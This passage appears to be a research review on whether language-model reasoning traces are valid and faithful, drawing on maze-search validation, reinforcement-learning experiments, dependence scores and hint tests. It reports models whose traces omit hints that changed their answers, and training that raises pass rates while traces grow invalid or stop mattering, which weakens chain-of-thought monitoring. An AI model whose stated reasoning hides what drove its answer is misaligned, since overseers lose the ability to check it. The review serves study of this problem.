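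The same uncertainty arises with mazes presented as pictures. *From Pixels to BFS* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 solved 96% of them, but notes that high accuracy doesn't imply visual planning. A model could turn the picture into text and run a breadth-first search on the text. With reasoning switched off, GPT-5.5 solved only 15%.

A valid plan also leaves open whether the trace describes the model's procedure.

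### Are broad, fresh and disguised tests enough?

Someone who treats pass rates as evidence of reasoning can make a strong case from these results. The tasks were new and came from eight domains with quite different rules, and a validator checked every action. Gemini 3.1 Pro did almost as well without the familiar names, even in domains it apparently didn't recognise. A sceptic has to explain how a model can write hundreds of legal actions in a row on an unfamiliar task without tracking the state. A shortcut that tracked the state and followed every rule would be hard to distinguish from reasoning. Teachers judge students in much the same way, by setting new problems and checking the full solutions.

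A model can do well on new tasks, even with the names disguised, and still be unable to plan outside the domains it was trained on. Belcamino, Attolino and colleagues (2026), in *On the Generalization Gap in LLM Planning*, trained a model with 1.7 billion parameters on tasks from ten domains. It then produced valid plans for 82.9% of new tasks in those domains. A version trained and tested with meaningless names, which changed from task to task, still reached 71.4%. Neither version produced a valid plan for any of 500 tasks from two other domains. Most of their actions were legal, but the plans looped or wandered without getting closer to the goal.

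A model could therefore solve new tasks with meaningless names using a skill that works only in its training domains, so the case for general reasoning depends on the variety of domains. All eight domains in the Corrêa study were public, and a developer could have generated unlimited training tasks from them, but the pass rates can't show whether any developer did. Nobody has shown that Gemini has the same weakness as this small model, and Belcamino and colleagues tested only two unfamiliar domains. Still, their result shows the need for a test on domains whose rules were written after the model's training ended.

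A high pass rate on standard planning tasks is a poor guide to performance on less standard ones. On the planning part of *MindTopo* (2026), a benchmark of topological puzzles, Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged only 4.2%. The newer GPT-6 Astra averaged 49.8%, and 81.9% on the easy level, where people scored 99.9%. These puzzles may be hard for reasons unrelated to planning, such as spatial perception, so the scores don't prove that Gemini's skill at PDDL tasks is narrow.

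A pass rate on solvable tasks also can't show whether a model can tell when no plan exists, the problem that the impossible River Crossing puzzles raised. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (2026) included ten unsolvable tasks in a set of 50. The best set-up solved 78% of the solvable tasks when it had to return a complete plan. Across all the experiments, the systems recognised an unsolvable task less than 10% of the time, although they almost never gave up on a solvable one. The models included older ones such as Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, so newer models may do better.

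## Do correct plans come with valid traces?

A plan validator such as VAL checks only the plan. Checking a trace by machine is harder, because reasoning models write in ordinary language and rarely spell out every step. Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Semantics*, avoided this problem by training small models from scratch to write their traces in a formal notation that a program can replay. The models solved mazes by imitating A*, a standard search algorithm. The team could check every step of a trace, whereas Shojaee and colleagues had replayed only the complete candidate solutions inside Claude's traces.

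### Replaying a search

A* finds a shortest route by always exploring the most promising cell next. It ranks each cell n by

f(n) = g(n) + h(n),

where g is the number of steps from the start and h is an estimate of the steps still to go. In these mazes, h is the horizontal distance to the goal plus the vertical distance, ignoring walls.

A* keeps an open list of cells it has found but not yet explored, and a closed list of cells it has explored. It repeatedly moves the cell with the lowest f from the open list to the closed list and adds that cell's free neighbours to the open list. It stops when it moves the goal to the closed list.

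The trace has one line per operation. A "create" line puts a cell on the open list, and a "close" line moves it to the closed list. Both lines give the cell's coordinates and its g and h values.

The example here is a three-by-three maze with (0,0) at the bottom left. The start is (0,0), the goal is (2,0), and there are walls at (1,0), (1,2) and (2,2).

| Operation | g | h | Open list afterwards, with f |
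|---|---|---|---|
| create (0,0) | 0 | 2 | (0,0): 2 |
| close (0,0) | 0 | 2 | empty |
| create (0,1) | 1 | 3 | (0,1): 4 |
| close (0,1) | 1 | 3 | empty |
| create (1,1) | 2 | 2 | (1,1): 4 |
| create (0,2) | 2 | 4 | (1,1): 4, (0,2): 6 |
| close (1,1) | 2 | 2 | (0,2): 6 |
| create (2,1) | 3 | 1 | (0,2): 6, (2,1): 4 |
| close (2,1) | 3 | 1 | (0,2): 6 |
| create (2,0) | 4 | 0 | (0,2): 6, (2,0): 4 |
| close (2,0) | 4 | 0 | (0,2): 6 |

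The route is up, right, right, down. A* never explores the dead end at (0,2), because its f is too high.

The validator reads the trace line by line, keeps its own copy of both lists, and stops at the first error. In this maze, the seven error types would look like this:

- **Parsing error:** a "create" line gives the coordinates but leaves out h.
- **Wall exploration:** the trace creates (1,0), which is a wall.
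- **Invalid neighbour:** the trace creates (2,1) straight after closing (0,1), although the two cells don't touch.
- **Already closed:** the trace closes (0,1) a second time.
- **Not in the open list:** the trace closes (2,1) without having created it.
- **Goal not reached:** the trace ends after closing (2,1).
- **Trace-plan mismatch:** the search is legal, but the model's final plan is up, up, right.

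A single error makes the whole trace invalid. However, a trace that closed (0,2) before (1,1) would break the central rule of A* without committing any of the seven errors. The validator therefore seems to check that a search is legal, but not that it strictly follows A*.

### Validity was high on familiar mazes

The main model had about 380 million parameters and trained on 500,000 loop-free mazes of 30 by 30 cells, each with an A* trace and the correct plan. It found a correct plan for 79.9% of 1,000 new mazes of the same kind, and 97.7% of those plans came with a valid trace. About 18 correct plans had an invalid trace.

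A second model was trained on mazes that have randomly placed walls and can contain loops. It solved 56.2% of new mazes of that kind, and 81.1% of its correct plans came with valid traces.

In Valmeekam and colleagues' experiment with the loop-free model, trace validity was a strong but imperfect predictor of a correct plan, although they describe a "pronounced lack of correlation" between correct solutions and valid traces. A valid trace reaches the goal and matches the plan, so it more or less guarantees a correct plan by definition. The strength of the relationship therefore depends on how often an invalid trace leads to a correct plan. The team tested the model on five kinds of maze, and it failed almost every maze of two kinds. On the other three, the published totals imply that at most about one invalid trace in ten led to a correct plan.

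The link between correct plans and valid traces weakened on longer searches. In a separate test, a model was trained on 50,000 mazes whose A* traces ran from 1,000 to 3,500 tokens.

| Length of the A* trace | Correct plans | Valid traces among correct plans |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 1,000 tokens | 72.8% | 93.2% |
| 1,000 to 3,500 (as in training) | 67.8% | 87.9% |
| 3,500 to 4,000 | 35.0% | 61.7% |
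| 4,000 to 4,500 | 16.2% | 51.8% |

The last figure rests on only 81 correct plans, so it could easily be off by 11 percentage points. It also understates how accurate the model was at each step, because a single error invalidates a whole trace. If an operation takes five tokens, a trace of 4,250 tokens has about 850 operations, and a validity of 51.8% means roughly one error in 1,300 operations. Within the training range, the same estimate gives about one in 3,500. So the model became less reliable on longer searches but still got almost every step right. The team's conclusion that it had learned the style of the algorithm without its mechanism seems too strong given that error rate.

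### Traces from the wrong maze

If a valid trace helps a model find the plan, training it on traces from unrelated problems should lower its accuracy. The team tested this by shuffling the traces among the training problems, so each maze kept its correct plan but had a trace that described a search of a different maze.

Models trained this way learned to write a well-formed search of the wrong maze. The validator rejected every trace, mostly for closing cells that weren't in the open list or for entering walls. Yet on familiar loop-free mazes, plan accuracy was 83.3%, compared with 79.9% for the model trained on correct traces and 10.0% for one trained on plans alone. On random-wall mazes, the model trained on swapped traces reached 89.1%, much higher than the 56.2% for the model trained on correct traces.

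This result held up when the team repeated the random-wall training with different starting weights and with a different shuffle. It shows that a model can improve greatly from training on traces without ever writing a valid one. When the team swapped only some of the traces, accuracy first dipped and then recovered as the share of swapped traces rose. The team concludes that the traces' consistency matters more than their meaning.

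A trace that fails the A* check could still carry information about the maze in some other form, because the validator only tests whether the trace is a valid record of A*. So even if no traces are valid, the model's plans may still depend on them.

The team repeated the experiment with Qwen3 8B, which had already been trained on ordinary text. They fine-tuned it on 50,000 loop-free mazes, with the A* operations written as fixed English sentences that a program could still parse. The table shows plan accuracy for the small models and for Qwen3, all trained on loop-free mazes. Depth-first mazes are also loop-free and have long corridors, while cave mazes have open chambers and loops.

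| Model and test | Trained on plans alone | Trained on correct traces | Trained on swapped traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small model, familiar mazes | 10.0% | 79.9% | 83.3% |
| Small model, depth-first mazes | 0.0% | 54.0% | 52.6% |
| Small model, cave mazes | 0.1% | 0.0% | 11.7% |
| Qwen3 8B, familiar mazes | 99.7% | 100.0% | 98.0% |
| Qwen3 8B, depth-first mazes | 78.2% | 99.3% | 76.6% |
| Qwen3 8B, cave mazes | 61.5% | 53.4% | 38.1% |

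Valmeekam and colleagues call the results largely consistent with the earlier ones, because fine-tuning with swapped traces raised Qwen3's score far above the 1.3% it got on familiar mazes before fine-tuning. But training on plans alone did that too, and adding swapped traces never gave a clear advantage. On depth-first mazes, where Qwen3 had room to improve, correct traces added 21 points over plans alone and swapped traces added nothing. The content of the traces mattered there, so the small-model result doesn't carry over to Qwen3 as fully as they suggest. They concede that Qwen3 may have already been trained on maze problems, which would explain its success without traces.

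Qwen3's results also show that trace validity can depend sharply on how familiar the maze type is. After training on correct traces, all of its correct plans on the three kinds of loop-free maze had valid traces, compared with only 33.7% on cave mazes and 6.6% on random-wall mazes. Qwen3 solved more than half of the cave mazes, mostly with invalid traces, so a high pass rate alone can't show whether a model's traces are valid.

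### When training rewards only the answer

The team next applied reinforcement learning to the small models, using 10,000 new mazes for each. The method, GRPO, samples several attempts at a problem and makes the model more likely to produce those that score better than the rest. The table shows each model's results on the kind of maze it had trained on.

| Traces in the original training | Correct plans, before and after | Valid traces among correct plans, before and after |
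|---|---|---|
| Correct, random-wall mazes | 56.2% → 89.1% | 81.1% → 43.4% |
| Correct, loop-free mazes | 79.9% → 89.6% | 97.1% → 98.2% |
| A quarter swapped, loop-free | 64.7% → 82.5% | 84.9% → 91.9% |
| Half swapped, loop-free | 61.8% → 87.9% | 81.2% → 73.6% |
| Three quarters swapped, loop-free | 60.0% → 91.2% | 30.3% → 13.2% |

The top row is the clearest example in this literature of how pass rates can mislead. Per 1,000 mazes, correct plans rose from about 562 to 891, but those with valid traces fell from about 456 to 387, while those with invalid traces rose from about 106 to 504.

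In the other rows, validity rose slightly for the loop-free model and clearly for the model with a quarter of its traces swapped, so this decline isn't inevitable. Mixed results are roughly what one would expect from a reward that ignores the trace, because validity can rise or fall depending on which habits happen to accompany correct plans. The paper reports one reinforcement-learning run per model, so the size of each change is uncertain.

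The random-wall model's mix of errors also changed. Across all five kinds of maze, the share of responses that closed a cell missing from the open list rose from 18% to 40%, while parsing errors became less common. The model may have learned to leave out "create" lines it didn't need. Such omissions would break the rules of the trace without harming the plan, which would be a much milder fault than a confused search. The published error counts don't show whether the increase came from these omissions or from confused searches.

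In *Reasoning Depth and Environment Complexity*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026) made the reward depend on both the answer and the trace. They trained a 107-million-parameter model on short stories in which objects change hands, break and get repaired. Some questions ask who ends up with an object. Others, called abductive, ask for an event missing from the story. A program parses each trace into a series of states and compares it with the reference. A wrong answer earns nothing, while a correct one earns 0.2, plus 0.8 if the whole trace matches.

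Zhu and colleagues also varied those weights. When they gave weight only to the answer, performance on abductive questions dropped below its level before reinforcement learning in both of the training mixtures they tried. Giving the trace a weight of only 0.2 reversed the drop. They count a response as correct only if both the trace and the answer match, so without separate scores for each, we can't tell whether the drop came from worse traces, worse answers or both.

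### Rewarding a trace for being useful

*Correct Is Not Enough* (Han, Shi and colleagues, 2026) takes another approach, TraceLift, for mathematics and coding problems. One model, the planner, writes only the reasoning. A second model, the executor, reads it and produces the answer. The executor never changes during training, so any improvement must come from the planner's text.

The reward is

0.5 × (score of the answer) + 0.5 × (quality of the trace) × (uplift),

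where uplift is the executor's success rate with the trace minus its success rate without it. Suppose the executor succeeds in all three tries with the trace but in only one of three without it. The uplift is then 0.67. If the trace has a quality of 0.8, the reward for a correct answer is 0.5 + 0.27 = 0.77. A well-written trace that makes no difference gets nothing from the second term, so the method can't reward good reasoning on problems that the executor already solves every time.

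For Qwen2.5-7B, this reward raised average accuracy on four coding benchmarks to 54.9%, from 52.3% when only the executor's answer counted. On mathematics, average accuracy rose from 64.7% to 69.2%. The gains for a newer model, Qwen3-4B, were smaller. A version that rewarded trace quality without uplift scored 51.6% on code, slightly worse than ignoring the trace, so traces that look good to a grader apparently don't always help the executor.

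The quality score comes from a model trained to imitate another language model's ratings of 6,000 groups of sound and deliberately damaged traces. Han and colleagues measure success by the final answers. They show that the new traces are more useful to the executor, but not that the traces contain fewer false steps, so the paper doesn't directly test the claim in its title.

### Where a search record first goes wrong

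An overall validity score doesn't show which steps fail. To find the failing steps, Li, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Heterogeneous Strategy Learning in Large Language Model Reasoning*, replayed traces up to the first error. Their puzzles start with a stock of resources and a set of conversion rules, such as "one A and one B make one D", and ask for a sequence of conversions that produces a target. Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters learned to write out either a breadth-first search or a depth-first search, which follows one branch to its end before backing up. After each conversion, the model has to label the resulting stock of resources as a new state or a duplicate of one it has already found.

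The team replayed 24,000 responses, found 5,318 first errors, and calculated the hazard rate for each kind of step. The models followed the search strategy almost perfectly, choosing the wrong state to explore next about once in 10,000 opportunities. They more often lost track of which states they had already visited. They went wrong about 28 times in 10,000 at steps that required labeling a state as new or duplicate, and these steps accounted for 92% of all first errors.

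The team then took 767 failed traces in which the first error was a wrong label. They restarted the model just before the error, four times with each kind of help.

| Help at that step | Valid plan | Valid trace and valid plan |
|---|---|---|
| None | 87.1% | 16.5% |
| The correct label | 87.7% | 44.5% |
| The whole correct step | 87.7% | 45.4% |

Supplying one word nearly tripled the share of fully valid responses but did not change the pass rate, so grading only the plan would miss almost the entire effect. The pass rate stayed the same because a labeling error in this puzzle doesn't always prevent a correct plan. A model that labels an old state as new wastes some effort exploring it again, and one that labels a new state as a duplicate loses a branch but may still reach the target by another route.

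The 16.5% figure comes from cases in which the model had already gone wrong once, so it doesn't measure ordinary performance. In 1,000 attempts, one fully trained 4-billion-parameter model wrote 996 valid plans and 983 legal searches. Of the valid plans, 979 came with a legal search and 17 with a faulty one. The gap between pass rate and validity was tiny for a competent model on familiar puzzles, as it was for the loop-free mazes.

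### Should anyone call it thinking?

Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2026), a group that includes several members of the maze team, argue more broadly in *Position* that researchers should stop describing a model's intermediate tokens as reasoning or thinking. They argue that a trace may resemble human reasoning only by accident, because models learned from text in which people explain their work, and that nobody should trust an answer because of that resemblance. They leave open the possibility that a trace can mean what it appears to mean.

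They also think the habit does harm. In one of their user studies, adding a trace or summary to an answer made people who couldn't check it themselves more willing to accept it, even when it was wrong. In another of their studies, long traces from DeepSeek-R1 were the most useful for training other models, but people rated them the least interpretable.

The paper objects in particular to treating trace length as a measure of effort, and the maze experiments give that objection some support. The rank correlation between the length of the loop-free model's traces and the number of operations A* needed was 0.98 on familiar mazes but 0.02 on random-wall mazes. The team also gave a maze-trained model 100 trivial grids with the start and goal in open space. The model solved five, and often kept writing until it reached the 32,000-token limit. Trace length may reflect how unfamiliar a problem is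 as much as how hard it is, which is another reason for caution about the shrinking traces in the Apple study.

Other researchers read traces differently. DeepSeek presented an "aha" in one of R1's traces as a sign of insight, and later work has looked for patterns such as backtracking and self-checking. Kambhampati and colleagues reply that such analyses are mostly qualitative and don't connect the pattern to the answer. Korbak and colleagues want developers to keep traces readable so that people can monitor models for dangerous behaviour, but they call this opportunity "fragile". Kambhampati and colleagues treat that as a concession, but it is only a partial one, because a connection between traces and behaviour is useful while it lasts, even if training could destroy it.

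The maze results are a better reason to doubt the strong version of the argument. Correct traces helped Qwen3 on depth-first mazes and swapped ones didn't, so a trace's meaning can affect performance. Small models that imitate one algorithm also differ greatly from R1, whose traces nobody wrote out in advance. And a validator can check whether a text describes a legal search without assuming that the model thinks.

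The paper recommends verifying answers instead of reading traces. This is sensible for a puzzle with a simulator if only a correct answer is needed. But verifying an answer doesn't show whether the method behind it would work on the next puzzle, and many real tasks have no simulator.

### Checking traces in ordinary language

All the exact results above come from traces in a fixed format. The free text of a commercial reasoning model must be translated before a program can check it, and the translation can introduce mistakes.

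Suppose a Tower of Hanoi trace includes the line "now move the small disk out of the way". A checker needs a peg number, so the translator has to supply one. It may hide the model's error by filling in the legal peg, or introduce a new error by filling in the wrong one. The model may also consider a bad move and reject it: "What if disk 2 goes on disk 1? No, that's illegal." If the translator records the question as a move, the checker will reject a valid passage.

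A strict format reduces the guesswork but can make formatting errors look like reasoning errors. The parser that Zhu and colleagues use turns a sentence such as "Mason gives the coin to Helen" into the coin's owner, holder and condition, then compares the whole series of these states with the reference. A trace that it can't parse counts as wrong. When the team tested existing models with three examples of the format in the prompt, Qwen3.5 scored 17.6% with 122 billion parameters and 49.4% with 35 billion. It seems unlikely that the larger model reasons so much worse, and it may have had trouble with the format.

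The reference can also be too narrow. For a missing event, it works backwards from the end of the story, so a model that found the same event by reasoning forwards would probably fail. The best existing model scored only 26.5% on these questions, perhaps partly because of this scoring.

The alternative is to have a strong language model read the trace. Li and colleagues did this for failed answers to difficult science and general-knowledge questions. GPT-6 Astra located 3,197 errors and proposed a small repair for each. Where the team could compare continuations with and without the repair, the repair raised final accuracy by 14.8 percentage points on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and by 1.6 points on the harder Humanity's Last Exam. The gain on GPQA-Diamond suggests that many of the errors were real and affected the answer, although a repair can also add information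 that the model didn't have.

An independent audit was less encouraging. It checked repairs for GPQA-Diamond answers by one of the two models, where the auditors agreed there was an error, and confirmed only 6 of 11. That sample is tiny, but it covers the easier half of the job, since the step was already known to be wrong. A validity score from a reader like this needs to be reported with the reader's error rate, including how often it marks correct steps as wrong.

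## Does the answer depend on the trace?

A checker can confirm every step in a trace without showing that the model used any of them. To test whether it did, researchers edit the trace and see whether the answer changes. Suppose a model is halfway through a Tower of Hanoi trace and has written that disk 2 is on peg 1. An experimenter changes this to peg 2 and lets the model continue. If its next moves start from the false position, the model is relying on the trace. If it gives the correct moves anyway, it may have known them all along, or it may have noticed the error and corrected it.

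### Cutting, corrupting and rewording

*Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023) sets out the standard versions of this test. Lanham, Chen and colleagues collected 100 traces per question from a 175-billion-parameter model on eight sets of multiple-choice questions. They then changed the traces in four ways: cutting them short and asking for an answer, inserting a mistake and letting the model continue, rewording them, and replacing them with dots.

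In one algebra question, 30% of a population own a TV, and 24% of those own at least four. In its trace, the model multiplied the two percentages and got the right answer, 7.2%. When the team changed 24% to 20% in the trace, the model calculated 6% and chose a wrong option. The answer clearly depended on the trace in this case, but it hardly did on other tasks. The first two number columns below show roughly how likely the answer was to change, averaged over the places where the team intervened.

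| Task | Trace cut short | Mistake inserted | Accuracy without a trace | Accuracy with a trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra) | 0.44 | 0.52 | 28% | 43% |
| LogiQA (logic) | 0.26 | 0.31 | 42% | 43% |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 0.12 | 0.21 | 68% | 71% |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 0.02 | 0.07 | 96% | 96% |

On LogiQA, the trace often changed the answer without making it more accurate, so a gain in accuracy is a poor measure of how much the answer depends on the trace. Rewording the traces made little difference, which suggests that their wording didn't carry hidden information. On most tasks, larger models depended less on their traces, perhaps because they could do the tasks without them.

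Replacing the trace with dots gave the 2023 model no advantage over answering directly, but dots do help some newer models. In *Reading Between the Dots* (2026), a DeepSeek model's accuracy on a simple addition task rose from 54% to about 72% when 100 to 500 dots, numbers or letters separated the question from the answer. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) reports similar gains for a large Qwen3 model, though dots never helped as much as an ordinary trace. These models can apparently do useful computation while processing irrelevant text. A fall in accuracy after removing a trace therefore doesn't prove that the model was using the trace's content.

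### Errors spread more on hard problems

Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, tested whether a model's answers depend more on the trace when the questions are harder. They took questions that Gemma-2-9B had answered correctly, put an error into one step of the trace, deleted the later steps and let the model continue. The error led to a wrong answer 3.9% of the time on GSM8K (school mathematics), 22.3% on MMLU and 40.9% on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of harder reasoning tasks. The model's ordinary accuracy on the three sets was 86.5%, 74.8% and 57.9%.

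The GSM8K errors were numerical and the others were false statements in words, so Jia and Mu also compared the same kind of error across tasks. Numerical errors caused wrong answers 64.5% of the time on the multistep arithmetic in BIG-Bench Hard, 16 times as often as on GSM8K. Jia and Mu attribute almost all of the variation they could explain to the task and less than 1% to the kind of error. That seems to understate the effect of the kind of error, because false statements in words caused wrong answers less than a quarter of the time on the same multistep arithmetic.

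A model can resist an inserted error by ignoring its trace, or by reading the trace and fixing the mistake. Both give the same final answer, but only the second model uses its trace. Jia and Mu asked a language model to tell the two apart. Among continuations that hadn't gone wrong, it classed between 4% and 89% as ignoring the error, depending on how they worded its instructions. Resistance to errors is therefore weak evidence that a trace is unfaithful, especially for reasoning models, whose training encourages them to check their work.

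### A score for dependence

Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, turned the cutting test into a score called Causal Importance of Reasoning (CIR). For a trace of T tokens, pₖ is the probability that the model gives its original answer after seeing the question and only the first k tokens of the trace. The score is

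CIR = (1/T) × [JS(p₁, p_T) + JS(p₂, p_T) + … + JS(p_T, p_T)].

JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how far apart two probabilities are. If m is the average of p and q, then

JS(p, q) = H(m) − ½H(p) − ½H(q), where H(p) = −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p).

It is 0 when the probabilities are equal and reaches its maximum of ln 2 (about 0.69) when one is 0 and the other is 1. The table applies the formula to two traces of four tokens each.

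| | p₁ | p₂ | p₃ | p₄ | CIR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First trace | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0 |
| Second trace | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.95 | 0.32 |

Cutting the first trace changes nothing. In the second, the JS divergence is JS(0.1, 0.95) ≈ 0.430 at each of the first three positions and 0 at the last, so CIR is 0.430 × 3/4 ≈ 0.32.

CIR also depends on how much the model writes after it has found the answer. Suppose the second model spends eight more tokens checking its work, with the probability staying at 0.95. Its answer depended on the first four tokens just as much as before, but CIR falls to 0.430 × 3/12 ≈ 0.11, below the 0.15 threshold Yu and colleagues use for low scores. Li and colleagues found that text after an apparent decision can also matter. When they cut traces at steps where eight open-weight models seemed to have settled already, the cut removed computation the model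 still needed on some tasks.

A high score can also mislead. Models rarely have to answer partway through their reasoning, so a changed answer may partly result from the unusual prompt. The last token of the second trace could also simply state the answer, which would make CIR high even if the preceding text were filler.

The second measure, Sufficiency of Reasoning (SR), tests whether another model can get the answer from the trace. Yu and colleagues delete the stated answer from the trace and give the rest to GPT-4o mini, once with the question and once without it.

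SR = 1 if the two resulting answers match, and 0 if they don't.

They acknowledge that this is a lenient test. In the salt-marsh problem described earlier, a trace containing only "multiply 21 by 16, wrapping round at 23" would pass even though it never shows where the 16 came from, because the verifier gets 14 with or without the question. SR also can't show whether the original model used the trace, because a different model is reading it.

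### Accuracy can rise while dependence falls

Yu and colleagues used these scores to study RLVR, which rewards only the final answer. They trained Qwen2.5-3B on each of 40 tasks from ReasoningGym, a collection of generated puzzles and exercises that includes the Tower of Hanoi. CIR fell on 19 tasks and SR on 17. Both rose reliably only on tasks where accuracy improved by more than 50 percentage points. But both also rose on a set of hard mathematics problems where accuracy improved by 45 points, so the cutoff isn't sharp.

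The extreme case was Llama 3.2-3B, another small model. After training on futoshiki, a number-grid puzzle, its trace read "reasoning process here", the placeholder text from its instructions. A reader could easily see that this trace contributed nothing, but most low-scoring traces were vague plans that looked relevant.

The team then trained the same Qwen model to answer directly, without a trace. On tasks where both CIR and SR ended up low, the version with traces finished about 5 points behind on average. On tasks where either score was high, it finished 18 points ahead. So low scores mostly occurred on tasks the model could learn to do without a trace.

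This suggests a harmless explanation for much of the decline. As a model gets better at a task, it may no longer need to write out steps it used to need. In that case, a low CIR means the task has become easy for the model, and isn't evidence of deception or a bad method. But it also means the trace is no longer a good guide to how the model gets its answers, and the rising pass rate doesn't show this. These were small models limited to 1,024 tokens of reasoning, so larger reasoning models may behave differently.

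### Two remedies and a side effect

Yu and colleagues found two ways to raise the scores. The first was to train the model on worked examples before reinforcement learning. On eight tasks with CIR and SR near zero, they trained it to imitate step-by-step traces written by OpenAI's o3-mini. With 64 examples, CIR ended at about 0.4 and SR at about 0.65, compared with about 0.05 and below 0.1 without any examples. Accuracy also improved, from about 30% without examples to between 50% and 63% with the larger sets.

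The second remedy adds CIR or SR to the reward for a correct answer, so it needs no expert traces. Rewarding either score generally raised both, and accuracy stayed about the same. A model could increase SR by copying the question into its trace, so the team also removed any restatement of the question and scored the traces again, and the gains remained. The extra rewards didn't reliably help on tasks the model could barely do to begin with.

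Yu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *CRoS*, had much less success with the CIR reward. They trained Gemma-3-4B on two kinds of puzzle and tested it on five others. With a reward for correct answers alone, its traces averaged 1,890 tokens and it solved 41.8% of the unfamiliar puzzles. Adding the CIR reward shortened the traces to 316 tokens and lowered accuracy to 34.2%, probably because a model can score well on CIR by writing less. If a trace contains little useful information, the answer remains close to a guess, and cutting the trace anywhere is likely to change it.

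This team's alternative, also called CRoS, shuffles the lines of a trace instead of deleting them, and measures how much less likely the original answer becomes. With this measure as the reward, the model solved 46.8% of the unfamiliar puzzles. It also became more likely to follow hints planted in the question, and less likely to decline questions that have no answer. Shuffling may suit puzzles less well than the team hopes. The order of a list of Tower of Hanoi moves is part of the information, so shuffling the lines destroys content just as deleting them does.

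### What can a model solve without a trace?

A simpler test is to turn the trace off. *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026) did this with three models, including a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model.

| Benchmark | Without a trace | With a trace |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 23.1% | 91.1% |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 16.8% | 84.3% |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 74.1% | 78.7% |
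| ARC Challenge (school science) | 90.5% | 90.5% |

The other two models showed the same split. *To CoT or not to CoT?* (2024), a review of earlier results, had already found that traces help substantially only with mathematics, logic and algorithms. Nwadike and colleagues suggest a reason. A model passes its input through a fixed number of layers to produce each token, which limits how many steps it can do in sequence. Writing down an intermediate result lets it start the next pass from there. Traces should therefore help greatly on puzzles with many dependent steps. GPT-5.5 fell from 96% to 15% on picture mazes when reasoning was switched off, which fits this explanation.

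When a puzzle asks for a list of moves, though, turning off the trace doesn't remove all the written working. Each move in the answer is an intermediate result that the model can read before choosing the next one. This may partly explain why the non-reasoning models in the Apple study did well on small puzzles. To remove the working completely, an experimenter would have to ask for a short answer, such as which peg disk 3 is on after move 100.

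The test also measures only whether a model needs a trace. A model may use a trace even when it could solve the problem without one. If it does need the trace, part of the benefit may come from the extra computation, as the experiments with dots show.

### Is a trace unfaithful if it leaves out a hint?

Hint tests change the question instead of the trace. The experimenter adds a line such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is A" and keeps the cases where the model switches to A. If the trace doesn't mention the professor, it omits something that changed the answer.

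Turpin and colleagues used this approach in 2023 and found that models justified the biased answers without mentioning the bias. Chen and colleagues extended it to reasoning models in 2025. Later papers report different mention rates for that study. Jia and Mu give less than 20%, while *Lie to Me* (2026) gives 39% for both Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, but by either figure most traces left out the hint. Chua and Evans found in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) that reasoning models still do better than older ones, but they caution that mentioning one planted cue is a narrow form of faithfulness.

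Partly because of such results, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, argue that nobody should treat a trace as an explanation without further checks. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, had replied to an earlier version that hint tests fail to distinguish an incomplete trace from one the model didn't use. A trace compresses a lot of computation into a few sentences, so it can leave out the hint and still contain steps that the model relied on.

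An ordinary hint test on three small models marked at least 80% of the traces as unfaithful. Those traces were then replaced with three dots. The answer changed more than 20% of the time in many of the settings, and 60% of the time in one. In the cases where it changed, the model had been using a trace that the hint test had marked as unfaithful.

Their best evidence comes from combining questions and traces from runs with and without the hint. Suppose that without the hint, the model gives the professor's answer a probability of 0.1. If the hint is added to the question but the original trace is kept, the probability is 0.3, so the direct effect of the hint is 0.2. If the original question is paired with the trace the model wrote after seeing the hint, the probability is 0.5, so the effect through the trace is 0.4. In the actual experiment, the professor hint had a statistically significant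 effect through the trace for every model and dataset, even though the traces didn't mention the hint.

A third argument is weaker. Zaman and Srivastava sampled many traces per question and measured faithful@k, the chance that at least one of k traces mentions the hint. With the professor hint, it approached 90% for one model at k = 16. They take this as a sign that the model usually detected the hint but didn't always have room to mention it. But a model that mentions the hint only 13% of the time, independently on each attempt, would also reach 89%. They reply that occasional mentions can't explain why the curves for two other kinds of hint stayed nearly flat. Very rare mentions could explain this, since a rate of 0.1% reaches only 1.6% after 16 attempts. The language model that judged the traces was also unreliable. By the team's own count, only 36% of the mentions it reported were real,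 and sampling more traces gives these errors more chances to raise the score.

The reply shows that a trace that fails a hint test can still be relevant to the answer, but not that the trace explains the answer well. Someone who reads a plausible argument for option A, without knowing that the professor's opinion shaped it, will misunderstand why the model chose A. The two sides disagree less than their papers' titles suggest, because Barez and colleagues still recommend using traces for monitoring, and Zaman and Srivastava don't claim that all traces are faithful.

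### What is lost in a summary

To cut a trace or insert an error, a tester needs the full text and a way to make the model continue from the edited version. Outsiders can't do either when a company shows only a summary. They can still add a hint, or turn reasoning off where the company allows it, and see whether the answer changes. But if the summary doesn't mention the hint, they can't tell whether the full trace did.

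Two planning papers disagree about whether Google's Gemini models show their reasoning tokens or a summary of them. Corrêa and colleagues write that Gemini models "expose reasoning tokens" in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, the 2026 version of their study of 360 planning tasks. Bohnet and colleagues say that the public interface gives a high-level summary and a count of the reasoning tokens, and they cite Google's documentation for the description of the visible text as a summary. Their account is more specific and is supported by the documentation. Corrêa and colleagues also used the official interface, so they were probably reading summaries too.

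They found that Gemini 3.1 Pro recognised only four of the eight disguised domains, but the model may have identified the other four in a passing remark that the summary dropped. Its good results in the other four are therefore weaker evidence than they seemed that it planned from the formal rules alone. The comparison of reasoning effort is more reliable because the token count includes the hidden text.

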